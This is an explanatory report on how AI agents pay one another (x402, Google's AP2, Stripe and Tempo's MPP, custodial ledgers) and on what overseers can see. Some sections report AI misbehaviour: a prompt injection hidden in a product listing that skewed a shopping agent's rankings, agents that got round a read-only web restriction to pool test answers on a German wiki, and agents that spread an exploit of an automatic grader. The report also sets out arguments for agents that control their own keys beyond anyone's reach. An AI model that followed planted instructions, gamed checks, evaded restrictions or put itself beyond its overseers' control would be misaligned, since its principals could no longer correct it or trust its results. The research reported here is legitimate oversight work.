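Analysts had already argued about these totals earlier in the year. On 7 March 2026, according to CryptoRank, Bloomberg published a figure from the x402 project's own website that put payments by AI agents at $24 million over 30 days. Levine, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, replied in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* that Allium's blockchain data showed only about $3 million for the same period. An analyst at Artemis, another data firm, then lowered the total to $1.6 million by removing wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles.

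The later census makes $24 million look far too high. Ling and colleagues found $44.1 million on Base in more than nine months, an average of about $4.7 million per 30 days. Over half of that was fictitious. But they took part of their facilitator list from Allium, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Reports can also describe similar data very differently. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, written with Artemis, puts x402's adjusted volume since launch at $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions and interprets this as sustained demand from machines. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the guide to a widely used set of blockchain data, goes further and classifies these payments as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. An analyst who relied on that label would count lnpay's 31.6 million transfers as business sales.

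### Counts from the summer of 2026

*The Web4 Agent Economy* found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days to early August, worth $639,049 in total. It counted 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers and concluded that x402 had an active market. But it did not filter out linked wallets, and its "sellers" are addresses that received payments and may belong to far fewer businesses.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports a total of $2.59 billion for August across Base and four other blockchains. The total includes every signed USDC transfer of the type that x402 uses, whoever submitted it. About 88% of it went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents buying services.

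The number of payments was lopsided too. One wallet on Base had made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, or about 250,000 a day, compared with an average of roughly 313,000 a day for all such payments on Base in August. On Polygon, a few hundred payers made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen recipients. Bitquery estimates that agents made about 2.2 million payments a month, excluding these two flows. It identifies agents mainly by the small size of their payments, so this figure includes ordinary scripts.

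Solana looked more like a market in Bitquery's data, where no seller received more than 5.4% of the payments. On one day in August, Bitquery counted over 800,000 payments of a cent or less, with fees covered by more than 15,000 accounts. Ling and colleagues had found that a single recipient took 65% of x402 payments on Solana. The difference probably comes from the counting rules, since Bitquery included any tiny payment whose fee someone else had covered, which it acknowledges also lets in spam.

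### The case for real growth

Chainalysis also found that the median time from a wallet's first deposit to its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, Grigera Naón reports. About 90% of the active wallets it examined received more money within 30 days, up from roughly 71% a year earlier. Chainalysis takes this to mean that developers have moved from trying out the technology to giving agents a budget for continuing work. Eric Jardine, its head of research, expects exponential growth as more sellers accept such payments.

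The shorter delay and higher rate of repeat deposits are better signs of use than a raw count, and both would be expected if agents were becoming regular customers. But an operator that funds a new group of wallets, starts them at once and keeps refilling them would produce the same changes. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would first have to remove linked wallets.

Chainalysis had been more cautious in June. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that the company had found growth slowing in early 2026. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) adds that speculation in novelty tokens had inflated the early count. Although 87% of x402 payments on Base are for less than ten cents, according to Chainalysis's later report, the TFTC article puts 95% of the value of agentic payments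 in transactions above $1.

Bitquery's data on sellers offers some independent evidence of a small, real market. Fewer than 6% of the addresses that received a payment on Base in July received another in August. But of the about 1,300 addresses that received at least ten payments in July, roughly three quarters were still active a month later. Some of these may be the centres of closed clusters, but others are probably businesses with returning customers.

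Sellers do offer real products and services through x402. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a summary of the Chainalysis report, lists the use of AI models as the largest category, followed by data and search. Wallets in the United States made 88.1% of the payments for AI models. Levine names Firecrawl, which collects text from websites for a cent a query, Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for software to use, and Freepik, which sells image generation. Sales teams' agents use StableEnrich to look up possible customers for a few cents each. Levine bought the data for his article from Allium through x402 for 47 cents.

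The mix of sales has changed quickly. Hodge found that speculative tokens and one AI analysis service dominated identifiable sales on Base in late 2025. A single payment contract took most of the money in the first half of 2026. AI services returned in the middle of that year, but their customers paid through an intermediary that passes agents' payments on to sellers, which makes it harder to tell from the ledger what an agent bought.

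### A few companies handle nearly all the money

USDC accounted for 99.6% of the value in Hodge's data, so one company, Circle, issues almost all the money that moves through x402. A few facilitators also submit most of the payments. Coinbase's facilitator submitted 64% of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base, and the top three submitted 89%. On Solana, a facilitator called Dexter handled 68%.

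In August, Bitquery found that 20 addresses had submitted nine out of ten of the payments it counted on Base. A single wallet had funded all 20, in matching instalments, but Bitquery could not work out who owned it. The one address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator had submitted no payments on Base during the period.

Monitoring these payments also requires different alerts from those that banks use for people. Hodge points out that nearly every x402 payment is too small to trigger a value alert, while payments are frequent enough to exceed almost any frequency limit.

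## Google's Agent Payments Protocol and card credentials for agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, adds a record of the user's permission, something x402 lacks. Under AP2, an agent has to present a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable statement of what its user has authorised it to buy. AP2 does not move money itself, so the payment can go by card or through x402.

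More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, supported the protocol's launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

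### What the mandates contain

The first version of AP2 had separate mandates for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which card or account. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

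| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and sellers | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | Seller |
| Closed Checkout | The seller's signed order and a hash of it | The agent, if the user is away | Seller |
| Open Payment | Limits on amount, payee, card and date | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
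| Closed Payment | Exact amount, payee and card, and the hash of the order | The agent, if the user is away | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |

The credential provider is the company, such as a digital wallet provider, that supplies the user's payment details. If the user is present at checkout, they approve the closed mandates themselves and the agent needs no open ones.

The agent drafts each mandate, but the user approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI model may control. All checks must also run in ordinary, predictable code. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could show the user one purchase and get a signature for another.

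The signature can be traced to a person in one of two ways. A bank or another issuer can give the user a digital credential in advance, and the user's device then signs with a key tied to that credential. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the credential reveals only the card network, the card's last four digits and an identifier, so the seller would have to ask the issuer for the user's name. Alternatively, the agent's provider can sign with its own key after the user has approved the purchase in the provider's app. The seller then relies on the provider's assurance that a person agreed, and only the provider's account records show who that person was.

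### Up to $120 for concert tickets

Suppose a user wants two concert tickets that go on sale while they are at work, and is willing to pay up to $120 in total. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for two tickets from a named seller and an open Payment Mandate with a limit of $120. The second contains a hash of the first, which ties the money to the tickets. Both contain the agent's public key and an expiry time.
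2. The user reads the limits on the trusted surface, approves them with a fingerprint and goes to work.
3. Tickets go on sale at $55 each. The seller signs an order that lists the tickets, the $110 total and the refund terms.
4. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate with its own key. Both contain the hash of the seller's order.
5. The credential provider checks the signatures, confirms that $110 is within the limit and that the user allowed this payee, and releases a payment token for this order.
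6. The seller checks that the hash matches its order and that the user allowed these tickets. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same order and collects the $110.
7. The seller and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the seller later changed the seats or the refund terms, the altered order would produce a different hash and no longer match the mandates.

The limits have to be specific enough for software to check. In an example from Google's documentation, a user wants two tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. AP2 defines only two kinds of limit on what an agent buys: a list of acceptable items and a list of sellers. The agent would have to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of ticket types, and the user would have to notice any mistake on the approval screen. A developer can define a new kind of limit, but a seller whose software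 does not recognise it must reject the mandate.

AP2 also limits what each company learns. The seller does not need the Payment Mandate, so it need not learn that the user would have paid another $10, unless it processes its own payments. The credential provider sees the amount and the seller, but only a hash of the order. AP2 requires the seller's signature on the order to include random data, because otherwise a company could identify the order by hashing every likely ticket order and looking for a match.

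### When the user disputes the charge

Each party holds different evidence if the user later complains:

| Party | Records | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket seller | Checkout Mandates and receipt | The signed permission covered these tickets from this seller |
| Credential provider, and the card network and bank if they received the records | Payment Mandates and receipt | The $110 was within the $120 limit and went to a permitted seller |
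| Payment processor | Payment Mandates and receipt | The payment belonged to this order |
| User, through the agent's software | All the mandates and both receipts | All of the above |

If the user denies ever allowing an agent to spend $110, the credential provider has good evidence against them. That evidence is weaker if the user says somebody else unlocked their phone. If the user received different seats from those in the order, the seller's own signature supports their case. But the receipt for the order does not prove that the tickets arrived, and none of the records would show that the agent had passed over a better pair of tickets for $90.

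The seller's and the credential provider's records can be matched because they contain the same hash. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep them, how a bank should request them or how it should settle the dispute. The bank cannot retrieve the Checkout Mandate automatically, so it may have proof that the payment was within the limit but still need the seller's help to see what the user bought. Who bears the loss depends on card-network rules and the law.

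### Manipulating an agent before it signs

A mandate also cannot show whether somebody influenced the agent's choice. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) attacked a shopping system they had built on the first version of AP2. Four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider. In every trial, the request was for outdoor basketball shoes. The user was present, and all the data were invented.

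In the first attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description, for example, to always rank that product first. The agent ranked the product first in all ten trials. The ranking clearly contradicted the user's request in six trials, and the product partly suited the request in the other four. In ten trials without the hidden text, no irrelevant product came first.

In the second attack, a malicious user asked the system for other customers' details. The system exposed another user's data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to retrieve such data in three more. This was a failure of the test system's access control and had little to do with mandates. Debi and colleagues recommend checking access outside the AI model, where a persuasive message cannot affect the result.

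Because there were only ten trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 69% to 100% for the ranking attack and from about 3% to 56% for the data attack. Newer models may do better or worse. Debi and colleagues measured rankings, not completed purchases, and users still had to approve the basket in this version of AP2.

Still, the ranking attack exposes a gap. The agent chooses the shoes before anyone signs, so it can follow a planted instruction when choosing and then produce a valid mandate. The user's approval helps only if they notice the problem. They see the shoes and the price, but may never see the better pair that the agent ranked lower.

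### Limits and confirmation

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, part of version 0.2, does not mention the study but accepts its main point. It considers preventing prompt injection infeasible and treats every AI model in the system as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on limits to contain the damage. In the ticket example, a manipulated agent could pay the full $120 for the worst seats on the user's list, but it could not spend $500 or pay an unlisted seller.

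The broader the mandate, the weaker this protection. A user who authorises "any two tickets under $120" leaves more room for manipulation than one who names the concert, the section and the seller. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide to the first version describes an Intent Mandate with a category, a budget and an expiry time. Version 0.2 adds a rule for checking each kind of limit.

Repeat purchases are harder to prevent. An agent that used one mandate to buy the $110 tickets ten times would spend $1,100, although each payment was below the limit. AP2 forbids this and directs developers to store the receipts that would reveal it where the AI model can't access them. But credential providers, networks and processors are allowed, not required, to reject overlapping mandates. If none of them does, the user depends on the agent's own software to follow the rule.

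Companies also have to interpret the numbers in the same way. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents, so $120 becomes 12000, but an example in the same document shows the limit as 100.50. Software that expected dollars would read a user's $120 limit as $12,000.

Besides limits, AP2 provides several ways to bring the user back into a purchase. A seller that cannot tell whether an order fits the mandate can refuse it and ask the user to approve the exact purchase. The bank can also ask the user for the kind of extra check that shoppers already know from online card payments. Both steps make the process less convenient. If sellers asked for approval every time, the tickets might sell out before the user answered.

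AP2 recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates and notify them about purchases, but it does not specify how a user who changes their mind could cancel a mandate from a separate wallet or banking app. Expiry is therefore an important safeguard. The mandates in AP2's example last for one hour, which would be too short for an agent waiting to buy tickets that go on sale next week.

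### What merchants, networks and banks see

OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol less than two weeks after AP2. It connects an AI assistant directly to a merchant's checkout, where the assistant pays with a Stripe token, as Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* describes. Stripe limits each token to one merchant and a maximum amount. The merchant receives the order and the token, but not the card number or the conversation in which the user explained what they wanted. Stripe knows the token's limits, but the user's bank sees a merchant charge that looks much like any other.

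Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses an earlier problem, which is how a merchant's website can distinguish a customer's shopping agent from a scraper or a fraudster's bot. Approved agents sign their web requests, and the merchant checks the signature against a published key. The merchant then knows which agent is visiting and may recognise the customer behind it. It does not learn, for example, whether the customer asked the agent to buy tickets or set a limit of $120.

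Mastercard Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token for use by a registered agent. The merchant can charge the token without seeing the card number, and the network and the bank can tell that an agent made the payment. The bank can therefore treat agents' purchases differently, for example by asking for confirmation. It can also usually disable a token without replacing the card.

These systems show who is behind a payment better than x402 does, because a bank has already identified the cardholder and somebody has approved the agent. They are weaker at showing what the cardholder wanted. Merchants, networks and banks do not routinely share what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for them to do so, and Mastercard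 has its own framework, called Verifiable Intent. Without such a record, a bank investigating the $110 charge could see the card, the seller and perhaps the agent, but would have to take the user's word for the $120 limit.

### When one agent hires another

All these designs are easiest to follow when one agent buys from one seller. Suppose instead that the user's agent hires a second agent to find tickets, and the second hires a third to watch the seller's website. The third agent finds the pair for $110 but cannot use the user's mandate, because an open mandate works only with the key of the agent named in it.

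The third agent could pass the offer back for the first agent to sign. The seller would then have a valid mandate from the user, but no sign that two other agents had influenced the choice. Alternatively, the first agent could share its key, which would make the third agent's actions look like the first agent's. Or the third agent could buy the tickets with its own money and resell them. The user's mandate would not cover that first purchase, and the resale would fail unless the user had listed the third agent as an acceptable seller.

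The helpers' fees raise the same problem. If the second agent charges $2 for its search, the ticket mandate does not cover the charge, because it allows payments only to the ticket seller. If the second agent then paid the third one cent through x402, nothing in that payment would link it to the user.

The current AP2 specification describes delegation of a mandate from one shopping agent to another as possible in principle but out of scope. Its verification rules do allow a chain with more than one open mandate, which suggests how delegation might work. Each agent would sign a further mandate naming the next agent's key, and the seller and the credential provider would check the purchase against every mandate in the chain. If the user allowed $120, the first agent $115 and the second $112, the third could spend no more than $112, the lowest of the three limits, so the $110 purchase would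 pass.

This would work for a single chain of agents, but not for one that branched. If the first agent gave the full $120 permission to two helpers, each could buy a pair of tickets at $110. Both purchases would pass every check, and the user would have spent $220. Preventing this would require a running total across all the branches. AP2's budget limit for repeated payments depends on the verifier keeping count, but two helpers might use different credential providers. AP2 also doesn't yet support splitting one Checkout Mandate across several purchases, partly because of the risk of duplicate orders.

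The FIDO Alliance may take this further. FStech's *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to develop open standards for agentic payments* lists trusted delegation as one of the alliance's three areas of work, alongside proof of users' instructions and ways to authenticate agents. The stated aim is to keep purchases within what users have approved, but this doesn't settle how far that approval should extend when agents hire other agents. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026), Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, wrote that there was still no settled way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction.

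### Adoption in late 2026

Many companies support AP2, but their number does not show how many purchases people make with it. Google's documentation was still at version 0.2 in August 2026, and its sample programs use simulated payment providers. Shoppers can also buy through Google without AP2. The company's agentic checkout feature buys directly on stores' websites, and purchases inside Gemini use the Universal Commerce Protocol, a separate standard that merchants can add AP2 to. Google expects AP2 to become critical once users start leaving purchases to their agents.

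In a May 2026 security study, Ling and colleagues compared x402 with AP2, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol. They found that x402 had by far the most traffic, though much of it was linked wallets paying one another. Outsiders cannot analyze AP2's traffic in the same way because its mandates stay with the companies involved.

The industry has not settled on one standard. FIDO's payments working group is starting from both AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols work together, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one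 standard to prevail, because probably none will. In the ticket buyer's case, the agent's provider, the seller and the bank could therefore each keep a different record of what the user allowed.

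## Exchange that leaves no public record of each trade

Each x402 payment in the counts from Base left its own entry on a public ledger. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and Tempo released in March 2026, can cover thousands of purchases with a handful of entries. Tempo is a blockchain startup that Stripe incubated with the venture firm Paradigm, according to *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain* (Weiss, 2026).

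MPP uses the same 402 reply as x402, but sellers can already use it to accept cards and Bitcoin as well as stablecoins. Armani (2026) reported in *Dune Digest 051* that the protocol's directory listed more than 100 services on the first day. One was Dune, which sold blockchain data to agents at five cents a credit without requiring an account.

An agent buying one item makes a single payment, which MPP calls a charge. An agent that expects to buy from the same seller many times can open a session instead.

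### 2,500 purchases for $5

Suppose an agent has to look up thousands of company records from a data service that charges $0.002 a call, and its principal lets it commit $5. Tempo's *MPP Sessions* describes how this works:

1. The agent's wallet deposits $5 in a program on Tempo's blockchain, which holds the money for this one seller.
2. With its first request, the agent sends a voucher, a signed message that lets the seller collect up to $0.002 from the deposit. The seller's server checks the signature and returns the record.
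3. The second voucher is for $0.004 and the third for $0.006. Each one gives a new running total and replaces the one before, so the seller needs only the latest to collect its money.
4. When the agent has finished, the seller submits the last voucher to the blockchain, and any unspent deposit goes back to the agent's wallet.

The $5 covers 2,500 purchases, and the public ledger needs only two transactions, one to open the session and one to close it. Tempo compares this to a petrol pump that places a hold on a card and charges the final amount once the tank is full.

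There may be more entries, because a seller can collect part of its money while the session is still open. Under the sample settings in MPP's *Sessions*, it collects once a minute, or sooner if spending is heavy. If the agent spread its 2,500 calls evenly over an hour, the ledger would show about 62 entries, or one for every 40 purchases.

Without a session, 2,500 separate payments would cost about $6.50 in fees, more than the price of the data, at the average network fee that Ling and colleagues estimated for x402 on Base. Stripe's *Machine payments* also lists a minimum of one cent for a single stablecoin payment and 50 cents for a card payment. A session lets a seller charge less than a cent per call, as long as it collects at least a cent at a time.

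### Who can see the purchases

The public can see the payer's address, the deposit, the amounts the seller collected and the refund. If the agent stopped after 1,800 calls, the ledger would show that $3.60 went to the seller and $1.40 came back. The ledger would look the same if the agent had bought 36 items at ten cents each. Outsiders also can't see when each purchase happened, which was one of the clues that helped distinguish ordinary customers from linked wallets on Base. They could still trace who funded the wallet.

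The seller sees much more, because its server has to answer every request, check every voucher and keep a running total of what the agent has spent. But the payment system doesn't require the seller to keep a list of the 2,500 requests, so none exists unless the seller or the agent's principal logs them. The vouchers are a poor substitute, because an agent may sign for more than it has used. MPP's software collects only what the seller has recorded as spent, but the blockchain cannot check that record against the actual calls.

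Stripe's records are less detailed than the seller's. When a seller takes session payments through Stripe, each collection of a cent or more appears in the seller's Stripe account, according to MPP's *Stripe*. For the hour of calls above, Stripe would have a record of about 60 payments of roughly eight cents each, but not of the individual purchases.

The principal approves the spending once, at the start. In Tempo's demonstration, the user authorises a $10 limit and the software then signs each voucher without further approval. A principal who becomes suspicious after 1,000 calls can close the session and recover $3. If the seller's server has stopped responding, the payer can still request the closure on the blockchain. The seller then has 15 minutes to claim what it has earned before the payer can withdraw the whole deposit.

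MPP's deposit cap applies only to a single session, so an agent that used up a $5 deposit could open another session and commit $5 more, unless its wallet also enforced a total budget. Sessions do not expire, and an unused deposit stays locked until somebody closes the session.

Tempo also proposes sessions for agents that hire other agents. A coordinating agent could open one session with a search agent, another with a summarizing agent and a third with a fact-checking agent. The public would see three sessions from one address, and each hired agent would have information only about its own part of the work. The coordinator's logs might be the only record of the whole job. If the search agent hired others and paid them from its own wallet, those logs could be incomplete.

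### How much people use it

MPP is still small. According to Visa, it had handled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 transactions by 21 April 2026, about five weeks after launch. Visa puts the average payment at a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to about 22 cents. Merit Systems' *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)* (2026) gives mid-2026 figures of 2.3 million transactions worth $314,400, sent from about 172,900 paying addresses to 5,200 recipients.

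Merit Systems defines a transaction as one paid call, but blockchain data can't show how many calls took place within a session. Allium's *MPP* describes a dataset with one row for each single charge, but only rows for events such as opening, collection and closing for a session. Dune also leaves out the usage between those events. A session with 2,500 purchases might therefore add only two or three to a public count.

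With sessions, the number of purchases can look far too low, although the total value is still correct. x402 had the opposite problem, because linked wallets made the number look far too high.

The counts for x402 may also become less complete. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (d'Argent, Roscoe and colleagues, May 2026) announced a similar system of deposits and running totals for x402. Sellers that adopt it no longer need a separate blockchain transaction for every request, though MPP's *Frequently asked questions* still lists that requirement as a drawback of x402.

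### When one company keeps the books

A session hides the number of purchases but still shows which two addresses dealt with each other. Circle's Gateway service can obscure this too. Buyers deposit USDC once and sign an x402 authorisation for each purchase. Gateway checks the signature, sets the buyer's money aside and credits the seller, who can deliver at once. It periodically adds up everyone's payments and sends only the net changes to the blockchain. The service is already running, and Circle says the smallest possible payment is a ten-thousandth of a cent.

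Suppose agent A pays agent B $3, and B pays agent C $2. The blockchain records that A is down $3, B is up $1 and C is up $2. It would record the same changes if A had paid B $1 and C $2, and B had bought nothing. If A and B paid each other equal amounts all day, neither balance would change. Money that went round in a circle, as it did among the lnpay wallets on Base, could disappear from the public record if the whole circle fell within one batch.

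Circle's system still has to process every payment separately. Circle calls the service non-custodial because a program in sealed hardware checks the buyers' signatures and calculates the new balances, and the blockchain rejects any batch that the program hasn't signed. These safeguards prevent Circle's staff from moving customers' money at will, but the system can still record who paid whom.

On a fully custodial platform, even the net changes can stay private. The company holds its customers' money in its own accounts and records each customer's balance in a database. When one customer's agent pays a cent to another customer's agent, the company lowers one balance and raises the other, much as a bank does for a payment between two of its customers. Nothing has to reach a blockchain until a customer withdraws money.

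The public cannot see such a payment, but the company that runs the platform can see the payer, the recipient, the amount and the time. It can also freeze either account and, if it checked its customers' identities when they joined, link the payment to a person or business. This makes the payment easier to oversee than an x402 payment between two anonymous wallets. An authority can demand the records from one company, if it knows the platform exists and has the power to do so.

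Independent researchers would be worse off without a public record of each trade. If the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues examined had been recorded only in a company's database, outsiders would have had to trust the company's own count.

### Answers on a German wiki

Agents can also exchange things without paying. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, as a message board. Researchers quoted in *Import AI 472*, Clark's newsletter on AI research, found about 18,000 of the agents' posts. OpenAI had apparently given the agents a task that involved looking things up on the web. The agents were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them, but they found a way around the restriction.

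The agents asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways to get around their restrictions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the task as a timed test. The agents were cheating because they could submit answers that others had found.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, discovered the posts in late August. They told Reuters they had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. The agents had used the wiki for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). After the report came out in September, volunteers began finding other sites where agents had gathered.

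The researchers say that the posts fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out about the activity, probably because the company stepped in. OpenAI later acknowledged the "wiki incident" and said it was working on rules for when to tell the public about such events. When critics asked why it had not disclosed this one earlier, the company replied that it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents.

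Anyone could have read the posts at the time, and they were easier to understand than a payment record because the agents described what they wanted in words. But a public record helps with oversight only if somebody looks at it, and hardly anybody visited the site, so the outside world did not notice for weeks.

The agents had improvised a way to communicate. Axios writes that they traded answers, but this was not much like a market. An answer on the wiki was free to every agent that found it, and the agent that posted it kept its own copy. Clark describes requests, shared results and tips, none of which requires a price, a debt or a promise to give something back.

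### Sharing in a recorded experiment

Google DeepMind saw similar behaviour in an experiment that Clark also describes. The company gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, a set of 71 mathematics problems. The agents could post on a shared board, send one another private messages and read a library of successful solutions. Their instructions forbade cheating.

After about an hour, when the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one of them found a flaw in the automatic marking system. The trick for exploiting it spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems. About 14% of the agents used the trick or were converted to it. Another 24% refused and objected, some by reporting the flaw or warning the others, and 62% never noticed.

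The agents used channels that the researchers had set up, so the researchers could later work out who had shared what and when. But nobody was watching the channel for complaints while the experiment ran, so the agents' reports did not stop the cheating. The agents also could not remove false solutions themselves. Google DeepMind's researchers recommend giving groups of agents shared channels that people can audit, along with ways to settle disputes and penalise offenders.

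This was not a market either. The system automatically copied every successful solution to the library, so an agent could not withhold its work until it got something in return. In barter, an agent gives another a result, computing time or a favour on condition that it receives something specific back. Neither the wiki posts nor the mathematics experiment documents such a deal.

Barter would be harder to monitor than payment. A payment record at least has an amount and a recipient, even if the reason is missing. To recognise barter, an investigator would have to read the agents' messages and work out that one agent had helped the other in return for help, perhaps given days later. If the messages no longer existed, the investigator might see only two agents doing useful work for each other.

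### Proving a fact without showing the data

Some designers use zero-knowledge proofs to keep payment details private while proving that a payment follows certain rules. These proofs are a type of cryptography that lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The IMF's *The Stablecoin Balancing Act* (2025) compares this to proving which poker hand wins without turning over the cards.

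The data service in the earlier example might want to sell only to customers whose identity a bank has checked. In a system the IMF describes, a government agency or an authorised financial institution checks a customer once and issues a digital credential, which the customer keeps in a private wallet. A payment then carries proof that the payer has passed the check, which the seller and the public can see without learning the payer's name.

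This kind of privacy is useful for more than keeping a firm's suppliers and strategy from its rivals. Tempo points out that a company that paid its staff on an ordinary public blockchain would publish every salary, and a payment processor using one would reveal how much its merchants sell.

Overseers can learn from a proof only what its designers chose to have it show. Proof of an identity check does not show that the agent followed its principal's instructions, or that nobody manipulated it. It also doesn't help an investigator find a harmful pattern across many payments that each satisfy the rules. The investigator would have to link the payments, which is difficult when the system hides the payers well. The IMF also notes that some users may stay with pseudonymous stablecoins that have looser checks, so the proofs would not cover everyone.

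Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential reveal one detail, such as a country of residence, and keep the rest private, but it depends on the holder's cooperation. If an authority needs to identify an unwilling payer, someone else must be able to connect the payment to the credential. The bank that issued the credential knows its customer, but it can help only if the payment contains information linking it to the credential. Anyone able to make that connection could also use it to watch lawful customers, so the rules about who may do this, and on what grounds, matter as much as the cryptography.

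Tempo's Zones are private blockchains connected to its main one. A zone's operator sees every transaction in it but cannot take users' money. Each user sees only their own payments, and the public sees only cryptographic proofs that the zone's transactions are valid. A company that issues a token can still block an address or freeze funds, and every zone must apply its decision. This Week in Fintech calls the design a deliberate compromise between auditors who want records, businesses that want confidentiality and users who often want anonymity.

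Tempo reports that selected partners are using zones, but Viem's developer guide, *Private Zones*, says they are available only on a test network and are unsuitable for real use. Agents cannot pay for MPP sessions from a zone, but they can use MPP to make single payments from one without revealing the payer.

How much oversight a zone allows depends on who operates it. A bank that ran one for its customers could watch for suspicious payments and answer an authority's questions. But Tempo also lets a company run a zone for itself, and then the company an investigator might want to examine would hold the only complete record of its agents' trades. The token's issuer could still freeze the money, but without the operator's records it might not know it had a reason to.

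## Agents that control their own wallets

A company that keeps its agents' payments on a private ledger can take the agents' money. A person who puts a private key in an agent's settings can do the same, because anyone with a copy of the key can empty the wallet. Some developers want to keep an agent's money out of reach of the people who launched it.

### Who can take the money back

Suppose a company gives $100 to the agent that writes its market reports. Its chances of getting the money back depend on the arrangement:

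| Arrangement | Who can spend the $100 | How the company could get it back | Who could switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited allowance | The agent, within limits the company sets | Cancel the allowance | The company |
| Custodial wallet | The wallet provider, at the agent's request | Ask the provider | The company |
| Key only the agent's software can use | The agent's software | Only if the software has a way to return it | The company or the host that runs the server |
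| Agent that also pays for its own hosting | The agent's software | Only if the software has a way to return it | The host |

*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a speculative design for agents whose principals have died, explains how software can have a key that no person knows. The agent generates its own key inside a trusted execution environment, like the one that holds Coinbase's wallet keys. Nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can copy the key, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. If the company in the example shut down the server, the agent would stop spending, but the $100 might become inaccessible.

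Most principals have little reason to give an agent sole control of its wallet. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), they deploy agents with wallets to make money, so they keep separate owner keys and collect the surplus.

An agent can also pay for its own hosting with donations instead of earnings. Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* describes a demonstration agent with a sealed key and a wallet on Base. Users send it USDC, and it buys more computing whenever its credits run low. No person approves these purchases, but the agent would stop running if users stopped donating.

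### The case for independence

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that agents should become economic peers of humans. At present, an agent cannot own anything or receive payment directly, because a person holds the bank account, the legal identity or the keys. Xu objects mainly on practical grounds. If millions of agents trade for fractions of a cent, people cannot review every deal, and a review would cost far more than the payment. Banks and courts are little help, because they deal with legal persons.

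Under Xu's proposal, an agent would generate its own keys and use them to create an identity that no government or company issues. A buyer would place its payment in a blockchain program that would release the money on proof that the agent had done the work. Each job would add to a public record of the agent's performance on that type of task, since an agent that reviews code well may write badly. Others could add evidence of misbehaviour. The agent could borrow against its reputation, and it would spend its income on processors, storage, AI models and the work of other agents.

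The promised benefits are that agents could trade with strangers immediately, sell services too cheap for people to bill for, and keep running without anyone's financial support. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers have a commercial reason to want such agents. An agent that does not depend on one platform can survive a suspended account or a policy change, so it may earn more over time.

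Much of the case for agents controlling their own wallets supports automatic payment but not independence. An agent with a $100 allowance can also make thousands of tiny purchases without a person approving each one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that software already uses ordinary financial systems, and that cryptocurrency's distinctive contribution is neutrality, meaning the network need not treat an agent's payment differently from a person's.

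A bad reputation is also a limited punishment, because an agent can create a new key and start again. It therefore deters only agents that have a good record to lose.

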